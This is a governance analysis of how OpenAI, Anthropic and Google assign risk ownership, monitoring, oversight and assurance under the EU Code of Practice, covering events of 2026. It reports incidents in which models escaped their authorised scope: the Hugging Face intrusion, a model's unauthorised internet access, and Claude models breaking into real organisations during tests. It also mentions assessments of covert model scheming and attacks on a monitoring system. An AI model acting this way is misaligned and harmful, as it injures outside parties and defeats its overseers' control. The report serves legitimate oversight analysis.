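There is a good legal reason for this choice, because OpenAI Ireland answers to the AI Office and the arrangement therefore puts a responsible board within the EU's reach. Its weakness is that the board is removed from the decisions. Altman or his designee accepts the risk, and the Irish directors sit on the board of a subsidiary, whose parent company can normally replace them. The Frontier Governance Framework does not mention any power of the Irish board to delay a model, see test results before a launch or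 overrule the chief executive. As directors of the legal provider, the board's members could in principle refuse to place a model on the EU market, which would be a serious power if they were willing to use it.

The Safety Advisory Group could not fill the gap because the people it would have to supervise appoint its members, although the Preparedness Framework uses the word "oversees" for the group's work too.

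#### Ownership

The chief executive accepts the remaining risk, decides on release and provides the resources for the framework, so he is the natural owner of systemic risk. The Code gives heads of research or products as examples of owners, but a chief executive responsible for both also fits the role.

The published documents give less detail about how responsibility is delegated. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions a Head of Preparedness, a Head of Safety Systems and a Chief Information Security Officer, but only as people who may propose changes to the document. The owners must also manage serious incidents. OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and teams that investigate these incidents, but it does not say which executive is in charge of them.

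#### Monitoring by an executive outside research and products

The Safety Advisory Group does much of the monitoring. It checks test results, judges safeguards and can ask for more evidence. But as a group, it does not satisfy the presumption, which requires a senior executive outside research and products.

A member of the group could still satisfy the condition. If the Chief Compliance Officer chaired it, for example, OpenAI would have a senior executive with the right task and no stake in the launch, whereas a head of research in that role would have a stake. OpenAI describes the group as "cross-functional", which suggests that people from research or products sit on it. Because the chair rotates, whether OpenAI meets the condition could change from year to year.

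The executives named in the Frontier Governance Framework don't settle the matter. The Chief Compliance Officer and the General Counsel are presumably outside research and products, and OpenAI conducts continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk functions follow the framework. These reviews are narrower than checking whether a model is safe enough. The Head of Preparedness works more directly on that question, but OpenAI has not published whom that person reports to.

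Based on the published information, OpenAI does not meet this condition of the presumption, though it may have told the AI Office more in its unredacted Framework. Failing this condition alone would not put OpenAI in breach, since the advisory group fits the Code's general definition of monitoring reasonably well. Without the presumption, OpenAI would have to show that a group can monitor the person who appoints its members and can make decisions without the group.

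#### Assurance

Neither framework mentions a Chief Audit Executive or an internal audit function for systemic risk. Three other arrangements cover parts of the job:

- Outside auditors regularly check OpenAI's information security, including against the ISO 27001 standard. The Future of Life Institute listed these audits when it looked for OpenAI's counterpart to the Code's assurance role in November 2025. They cover the protection of model weights and data, which is only one part of systemic risk.
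- OpenAI's legal function decides which factors the yearly assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework considers. If the assessment finds that OpenAI did not follow its own rules, the company promises a plan to fix the problem. But the legal function also manages changes to the document, so it partly checks its own work.
- Since November 2026, four outside organisations have had agreements to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

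ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's role. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR, which wrote the template Framework based on the Code, will assess alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, primarily for OpenAI's researchers.

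The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. The conditions he quotes for Apollo are fairly strong on some points. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

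This is more outside scrutiny of the models themselves than an ordinary audit would bring. Assurance under the Code is still a different task. It would require someone to tell the Irish board or the Safety and Security Committee whether, for example, the advisory group received the right reports in time. In the accounts by ITPro and Mowshowitz, none of the four organisations has that task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the programme a pilot. OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government, so the company probably did not design the programme with Commitment 8 in mind.

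### What the events of 2026 reveal about who decides

From July to September 2026, OpenAI made several decisions that tested its chain of responsibility. The table compares these decisions with the roles in the Preparedness Framework.

| Date | Decision | Who decides under the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stop some uses of models in research after the Hugging Face intrusion | Unclear |
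| 7 August | Treat the unreleased model Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity, and pause some of the work on it | The advisory group assesses, the chief executive or a designee decides |
| August | Pause some training for two weeks and hold the largest planned run for longer | The same for Astra, unclear for other models |
| 28 August | Restart the large run | The same |
| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical and judge its safeguards sufficient for release | The same |
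| September | Shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The same |

OpenAI announced the August and September decisions about Astra in three statements, all written in the first person plural. None mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee or the board of OpenAI Ireland, and none identifies an executive as the decision-maker.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the intrusion happened while the company's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI afterwards stopped its most advanced models from running in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before that work could resume.

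It isn't clear that anyone in the chain was responsible for the evaluation. The advisory group reviews deployments, which include important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also select a model in development for review if it expects severe risk at that stage. An evaluation run by researchers doesn't fit easily into either category. OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The Preparedness Framework does not show who made that choice.

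Assigning responsibility release by release matters more for the Code than the missing job titles. The AI Act also covers risks from development, so this approach can leave no one responsible for part of the risk.

#### The August pause

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

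In this case, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model came near the Critical level, but the published version still had no Critical standard when Astra arrived. The company therefore had to write the standard and apply it to Astra in the same few weeks. It let work on Astra continue where the new controls were in place, which is defensible if those controls amounted to a Critical standard. Under Appendix B, the advisory group reviews changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI did not say whether the group had reviewed these controls.

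In its 18 August statement, OpenAI described a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

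Altman came closest to taking personal responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes his post on X that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. The post is consistent with Appendix B, which makes him the decision-maker, though a chief executive would probably defend a pause like this no matter who had proposed it.

The same statement contains the clearest published rule about who may stop an activity. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule gives operational staff a power that Appendix B does not mention. The three teams, including research, share the decision, and OpenAI does not explain what happens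 if they disagree.

#### The designation of Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. It also judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, with access to the most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

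Under the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group makes these two judgments separately, and the chief executive then decides. The Future of Life Institute notes that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (the safety report that accompanies a release), the group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model had reached the High threshold. This is good evidence that the process works for an ordinary release. For Astra, however, OpenAI announced the conclusion without saying what the group had advised, and left the details of its testing to the system card.

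On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to selected customers and rated it Critical, the same level as Astra, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Journal*'s report, as relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters attributes the decision to shelve the release to the company.

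Earlier that month OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet on 20 September. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that the pause lasted 11 days. It also describes a new "Control Room" system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, but does not identify who may give the command.

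OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026 contains the most recent description of the decision chain. OpenAI has added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's committee. Under the April 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered release. If "may" is deliberate, that review has become optional, but the word could also be loose phrasing in a general statement. A revised Preparedness Framework could clarify this.

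These events are strong evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop the company's most valuable work, because the pauses delayed its flagship model and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. They are much weaker evidence that the company has separated the four responsibilities, because outsiders couldn't tell a pause that Altman ordered on his own from one that the advisory group recommended or the board imposed. The dates also don't show whether anyone objected to the restart on 28 August.

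### Resources and risk culture

OpenAI has published an unusually specific figure for computing power, one of the resources listed in Measure 8.2 of the Code. On 18 August it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of trained models) that it monitors. Few companies would devote that much computing power to monitoring just for appearances. Appendix B makes the chief executive responsible for resources, and OpenAI's board could oversee how they are allocated by requiring reports.

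On risk culture, the Preparedness Framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations under a Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can also ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, though OpenAI can limit what it shares when information is highly sensitive. These summaries are valuable because they let staff outside the group see when Altman has gone against its advice, at least if he has announced his decision.

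This culture came into dispute in late 2026. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, they asked the company to protect open discussion of safety and warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's reply that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns.

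The published accounts do not show which side is right. The Code's indicator on retaliation concerns disclosures to the authorities, so it does not obviously cover this dispute. The indicators on open communication and on staff feeling comfortable raising concerns are more relevant. An anonymous staff survey, which the Code suggests, would be better evidence than either side's statement.

In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face intrusion one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. A trial could make public internal records of who decided what in the summer of 2026, which the Code has so far not required OpenAI to publish.

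## Anthropic: responsibility under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, sets out who decides on the risks of the company's models. Anthropic rewrote the RSP as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, gives most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. METR's index of company policies lists no newer version.

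### Which document answers to the Code

When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it expected the Framework that the Code requires to build on the RSP. In December 2025 it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which it described as its compliance framework for SB 53, California's frontier AI law, "and other regulatory requirements". The RSP stayed voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) confirms that the company uses separate documents to address legal requirements that the RSP does not cover.

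The December announcement lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. By July 2026 the description on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, also included harmful manipulation. Neither text mentions the EU, but the Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, so Anthropic probably had the EU in mind. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, lists a version of the FCF dated March 2026, between the two descriptions.

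If the FCF is Anthropic's Framework for EU purposes, it must allocate responsibility, at least in the version that the AI Office receives. Anthropic's two summaries of the FCF mention risk tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights (a model's trained parameters) and incident response, but no roles. The RSP describes roles in detail, but for a narrower set of risks. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks or manipulation.

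This leaves a gap similar to OpenAI's. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the RSP, but the policy does not show whether the same person is responsible for the cyber risks in the FCF. Anthropic may well use the same people for both documents, which would be practical.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports another objection, by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the FCF has no binding provisions on internal deployments, meaning models that Anthropic uses only within the company. If he is right, the rules for those models depend on a voluntary policy that Anthropic can change with its board's approval, even though the Code also covers risks that arise before a release.

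### How version 2.2 divided the decision

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and was in force when the Code came out. Under it, staff compared new models with capability thresholds, such as the ability to automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. They collected the evidence in a Capability Report, and a Safeguards Report covered the protections a model needed once it passed a threshold.

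The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. They informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. The Trust can elect members of the company's board, and over time a majority of them. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and come from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust's influence under version 2.2 was indirect, since it could help choose the people who supervise the chief executive but had no vote on whether to release a model.

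Amodei and the officer also had a fixed rule to apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The two could get the facts wrong or interpret them generously, but the policy determined what should follow from them.

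### What version 3 moved, kept and dropped

Anthropic (2026) said one aim of version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version kept the two decision-makers but changed much of what surrounds them.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capability and Safeguards Reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
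| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer | The same two, but the board and the Trust must also approve in one situation |
| Standard | Fixed safeguards for each threshold | Whether the benefits justify the risks |
| The Trust's part | Receives decisions, gives advice on policy changes | Also receives regular briefings, can request an external review and must approve the reviewers |
| Who receives reports of non-compliance | The officer | The officer or another executive, and a board member if the report concerns the officer |

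Under version 3.4, Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues and, usually, comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that depend on it. They promptly share the approved report, their decision and the internal criticism with the board and the Trust, so the board normally learns of the decision after it is made.

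The exception applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the only point in the RSP where the Trust can block a risk decision. A check makes sense here because almost any company in a race could make the same argument in good faith. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role". If the chief executive and the officer do, they also decide whether they need approval from the board and the Trust.

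Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other cases it can pause but has not promised to. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer therefore have to weigh benefits against risks where they used to apply a rule. This added discretion makes it more important that someone with no stake in the launch can challenge them.

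Version 3 also loosened the link between reports and releases, so Risk Reports don't accompany each new model. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis. The officer still approves the release, but the steps for collecting internal criticism and informing the board apply to Risk Reports, not to these analyses. Anthropic could therefore release a new flagship model without formally reporting to its board under the RSP, although the Trust's regular briefings should cover the release.

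#### Who reviews a Risk Report from outside

Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that an omission is this important. Since version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, the Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, even one that doesn't meet these conditions.

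The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and the Trust must approve them. They see nearly everything and can publish their criticism, subject to confidentiality. Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, and they then have 30 days to comment. They would therefore usually be judging a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later.

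METR has already done some of this work, reviewing the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. According to Mowshowitz, METR has questioned the methodology of an Anthropic Risk Report but affirmed that the risk is low.

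### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and lists six duties:

1. proposing updates to the policy;
2. approving relevant decisions on developing or releasing models;
3. checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy;
4. overseeing how the company implements the policy, including whether the work has sufficient resources;
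5. receiving reports of non-compliance and dealing with them;
6. deciding how to interpret the policy in doubtful cases.

The second duty gives the officer more power than Commitment 8 requires anyone to have. On the natural reading, a release needs the consent of both the officer and the chief executive, so either can stop it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The RSP has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not specify who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can dismiss them. The officer's veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace them at any time.

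The policy does not name the officer. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Responsible Scaling Policy with Clearer Safety Tiers*, a secondary source, names Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, apparently as of the October 2024 revision. Anthropic may have appointed someone else since.

The officer's role under the Code depends on who holds the post. If Kaplan is still the officer, he fits the Code's description of a risk owner well, because a chief science officer normally leads or shapes the research that produces new models. He cannot then be the separate executive who monitors the owners. If the officer has no role in research or products, Anthropic has a monitoring executive with unusually strong powers. The RSP allows either arrangement.

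### The four responsibilities

| Responsibility | Who appears to hold it | Level | Does it fit the Code's presumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board and independent body | Probably, through the Trust |
| Ownership | The chief executive, probably with the officer | Top executives | Probably |
| Support and monitoring | The officer, if separate from research and products | Senior executive | Not if the officer is the chief science officer |
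| Assurance | No named role; a yearly outside review and an internal one | Outside firm and unnamed staff | Partly |

The RSP involves the whole board and does not mention a risk committee, so the board alone would not meet the Code's presumption for oversight. The presumption can also be met through "suitable independent bodies", and few companies have a body that fits that description better than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members have no financial interest in the company, and the policy entitles them to Risk Reports and regular briefings. They can also request an outside review, so they don't have to rely entirely on what executives tell them.

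A weak point in the case is that the Trust receives most decisions after they are made and, outside the marginal-risk exception, can object but not overrule. Its main power is over who sits on the board, which is a slow and blunt way to influence one release. That power could become more important, because Anthropic launched the roadshow for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*, and public shareholders will add to the commercial pressure on the board. The Trust also addresses the public directly in a closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

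Amodei is responsible for both research and products and approves each Risk Report, so he is the clearest risk owner. Version 3.4 of the policy mentions "internal subject matter experts" who assess the risks but does not identify the operational managers responsible for particular safeguards.

**Monitoring.** If the officer is in effect a risk owner, the RSP gives no other executive the monitoring role. In October 2024 Anthropic planned an Executive Risk Council, but only to oversee its security programmes, which address one part of systemic risk. Anthropic would then fall outside the Code's presumption for monitoring, as OpenAI appears to. It could still argue that the Trust, the outside reviewers and the staff who criticise the draft reports together fill this role, but none of them is a senior executive or takes part in the company's daily decisions.

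**Assurance.** Anthropic promises an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in the RSP, and it regularly reviews its own implementation. This is closer to the Code's idea of assurance than OpenAI's security audits are, because the reviews cover the risk process itself. The outside review covers only procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the officer had approved a Risk Report but not that the report was right. The RSP does not specify who receives the findings, whereas under the Code they should reach the overseers. Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, which gives further assurance about its management but less about particular risks.

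An older example of what the internal review can find dates from October 2024, when Anthropic published four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. In one case it had finished its evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal in all four. Publishing such small failures is a good sign. But in three of the four cases the remedy included changing the policy, and after the late evaluations Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six.

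Measure 8.2 of the Code covers resources. Under the RSP, the officer oversees whether the work has enough of them, but the policy sets no amounts. Anthropic relies partly on the public goals for security, alignment and safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls these goals a "forcing function" for work that may conflict with immediate commercial priorities. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them, one of which was to launch ambitious research projects on security. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic assesses its own progress.

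### Reporting a breach

Under earlier versions of the RSP, staff could report a possible breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This was a flaw because the officer also approved decisions that staff might criticise in a report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to offer a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

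Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report proves correct, and record its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, which lets it notice if an investigator confirms very few. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell the board and may tell the public.

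Anthropic promises in the RSP that people who make reports will be protected from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid staff to criticise the company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic updated its separate policy on non-compliance and retaliation in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

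Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes three main channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the RSP.

This arrangement is strong by the Code's indicators of a healthy risk culture, but it has two gaps. The anonymous channel covers commitments under the RSP, so it is unclear whether employees should use it to report a breach of the FCF, the document with legal force. The RSP's protection also covers reports within the company, not disclosures to the authorities. California's SB 53 has its own whistleblower protections, which may matter more to staff in San Francisco.

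Employees also have a role, because they are among the few people who can compare a public Risk Report with the full one. Before version 3.4, Anthropic shared the unredacted report with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises to share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company gave its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. It would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet about a misleading public report.

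### Decisions in 2026

#### The determination on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced its determination that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Version 2.2 was still in force, so Amodei and the officer were responsible for the decision. Anthropic wrote the announcement in the first person plural and did not say what either of them had concluded or whether staff had disagreed.

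Anthropic admitted in the announcement that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that the threshold had been reached, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement. METR published its review of that report a month later, on 12 March.

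Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 replaced the threshold. The current one is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic has adjusted the definition twice since February. The July adjustment clarified that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

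The company explained this by saying that the threshold should capture the start of a dramatic acceleration. But the threshold also determines when an external review becomes compulsory and when the promises to delay a model apply. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the definition, and then decide whether a model meets it. The only check on the changes they propose is that the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Whether a model meets the definition is no longer a remote question, since Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, according to the company's own figure, which Mowshowitz cites.

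#### The breaches during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the first in April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic said in a statement on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. When it resumed the evaluations, it imposed security requirements on the organisations that run them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

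Someone at Anthropic can therefore stop valuable work, as someone at OpenAI can, but the RSP does not specify who. The officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models, which could include pausing training, but the policy does not assign anyone the power to halt a test that has gone wrong. The FCF covers the response to safety incidents, so it or an internal procedure may assign that power.

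Anthropic's explanation of the breaches also bears on who should monitor risk. In the list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin refers to a letter in which the company told Congress that misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents. Anthropic later walked the letter back. A misconfigured test is mainly a security failure, while a model that attacks strangers because of its own goals falls under the RSP's threshold for misaligned systems, and the officer has to answer for it. An executive with no part in training the models would be the natural choice to decide which explanation is right, but the RSP does not clearly provide for one.

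## Google: responsibility under the Frontier Safety Framework

Google manages severe risks from its models under a single public document, the Frontier Safety Framework, while OpenAI and Anthropic each use two. Google DeepMind, the Google research unit that builds the Gemini models, first published the framework in May 2024. The current text is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest version in late July, and Google used thresholds from it in October to assess its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon.

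Version 3.1 of the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI systems that speed up AI research or undermine human control. Google therefore avoids a problem at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the document that allocates responsibility covers fewer risks than the one written for regulators. But Google has published less than either company about the people who make these decisions.

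### From three councils to a "governance function"

The framework centers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels to identify models that may soon reach them.

In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) named three bodies that could act on such an alert: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) One or more such bodies would review and approve the company's response plan.

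Google removed the three names in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the AI Act's duties for these models began to apply. Version 3.1 does not restore the names, and neither version explains the removal.

| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the response to an alert | Bodies "such as" the three councils | Not specified | Not specified |
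| Who accepts the risk at a critical level | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | The "appropriate governance function" | The same function, which also decides at lower "tracked" levels |
| Which uses need that decision | General release | External release, and large internal use of models that could speed up AI research | External release, and high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight |
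| Who checks that Google follows the framework | The AGI Safety Council, periodically | Unnamed governance bodies review a yearly assessment | The same |

Since version 3.0, Google's framework has not required anyone to approve a response plan. That includes plans that consist of moving the alert threshold, which version 3.1 allows if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. The later versions also omit version 2.0's statement that a plan could put deployment or further development on hold until Google had adequate safeguards.

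In other respects the framework became stricter. Version 2.0 required a review only before general release, while the later versions also require one for other external releases and some internal uses. The tracked levels in version 3.1 extend the framework to models that could cause significant but not severe harm.

Version 3.1 also added a one-paragraph section on governance. Google says there that responsibilities for assessing and mitigating risk "are clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalation. This is close to the wording of Commitment 8, under which signatories commit to defining clear responsibilities at all levels. Google thus asserts that it has met this commitment without showing how. The version that the AI Office receives may well contain more detail.

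Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomed Google's decision not to write a separate compliance document. It criticised the framework's section on responsibility for not establishing who takes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### The councils and forums

Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes two of the three councils as they stood in March 2026. Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, mentions two governance bodies that version 2.0 did not.

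| Body | Where it sits | What it does | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises research and product teams | Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Works to protect the unit's processes, systems and research against extreme risks from future AGI | Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist |
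| Trust & Compliance Council | Google, judging by its name | Could approve response plans under version 2.0 | Not stated |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves model releases | Not stated |
| AGI Futures Council | Between Google and Alphabet | Advises Alphabet's board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Not stated; its members are Google senior managers and Alphabet directors |

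The chairs may have changed since March. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* mentions a leadership reshuffle at DeepMind without giving details.

The Launch Review forum is probably the most important of the five, because Google describes it as the body that approves model releases. The framework's "appropriate governance function" could be this forum or a council that reports to it, and the difference affects who can stop a release. If a council accepts the remaining risk and the forum then decides on the launch, a model needs two approvals. If the forum does both, the people who want to launch may also judge whether the risk is acceptable.

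### The four responsibilities

| Responsibility | Who appears to hold it | Level | Does it fit the Code's presumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Unclear: a council, or Alphabet's board | Senior employees or board | Only if Google has given the task to a board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Probably the executives behind the Launch Review forum | Senior executives | Probably |
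| Support and monitoring | The Responsibility and Safety Council, and perhaps King in person | Senior executives | Possibly, through King |
| Assurance | No named role | Unnamed reviewers and outside certifiers | Not on the published information |

Ownership has to lie with people who can change how Google builds and releases its models. The forum's approval power suggests that these people are in Google DeepMind, but the Code's presumption requires senior executives rather than a forum. Google would satisfy it by making the forum's leading members from research and products personally responsible. The company has probably done something like this, though neither the framework nor the *Progress Report* identifies the owners.

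Google has a better candidate for the monitoring role than OpenAI. King's title places her outside research and products, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes her as in charge of responsibility at DeepMind. The council she co-chairs evaluates projects and advises the teams running them, which is almost exactly what the Code means by support and monitoring.

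Google has divided the subject between its two DeepMind councils. King's council works from the AI Principles, Google's general rules for acceptable AI, which cover far more than systemic risk. Legg leads the council for extreme risks, but his title suggests a role in research, and he may be too close to that work to meet the presumption. Google could solve this by giving King, the executive with the clearest independence, explicit responsibility for monitoring under the framework. Her reporting line, which the council's web page does not give, would still matter.

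For assurance, the framework requires a yearly assessment of whether it is still adequate and whether Google has followed it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. Google does not specify who carries out the assessment, so the assessor could be an internal auditor or the team that wrote the framework.

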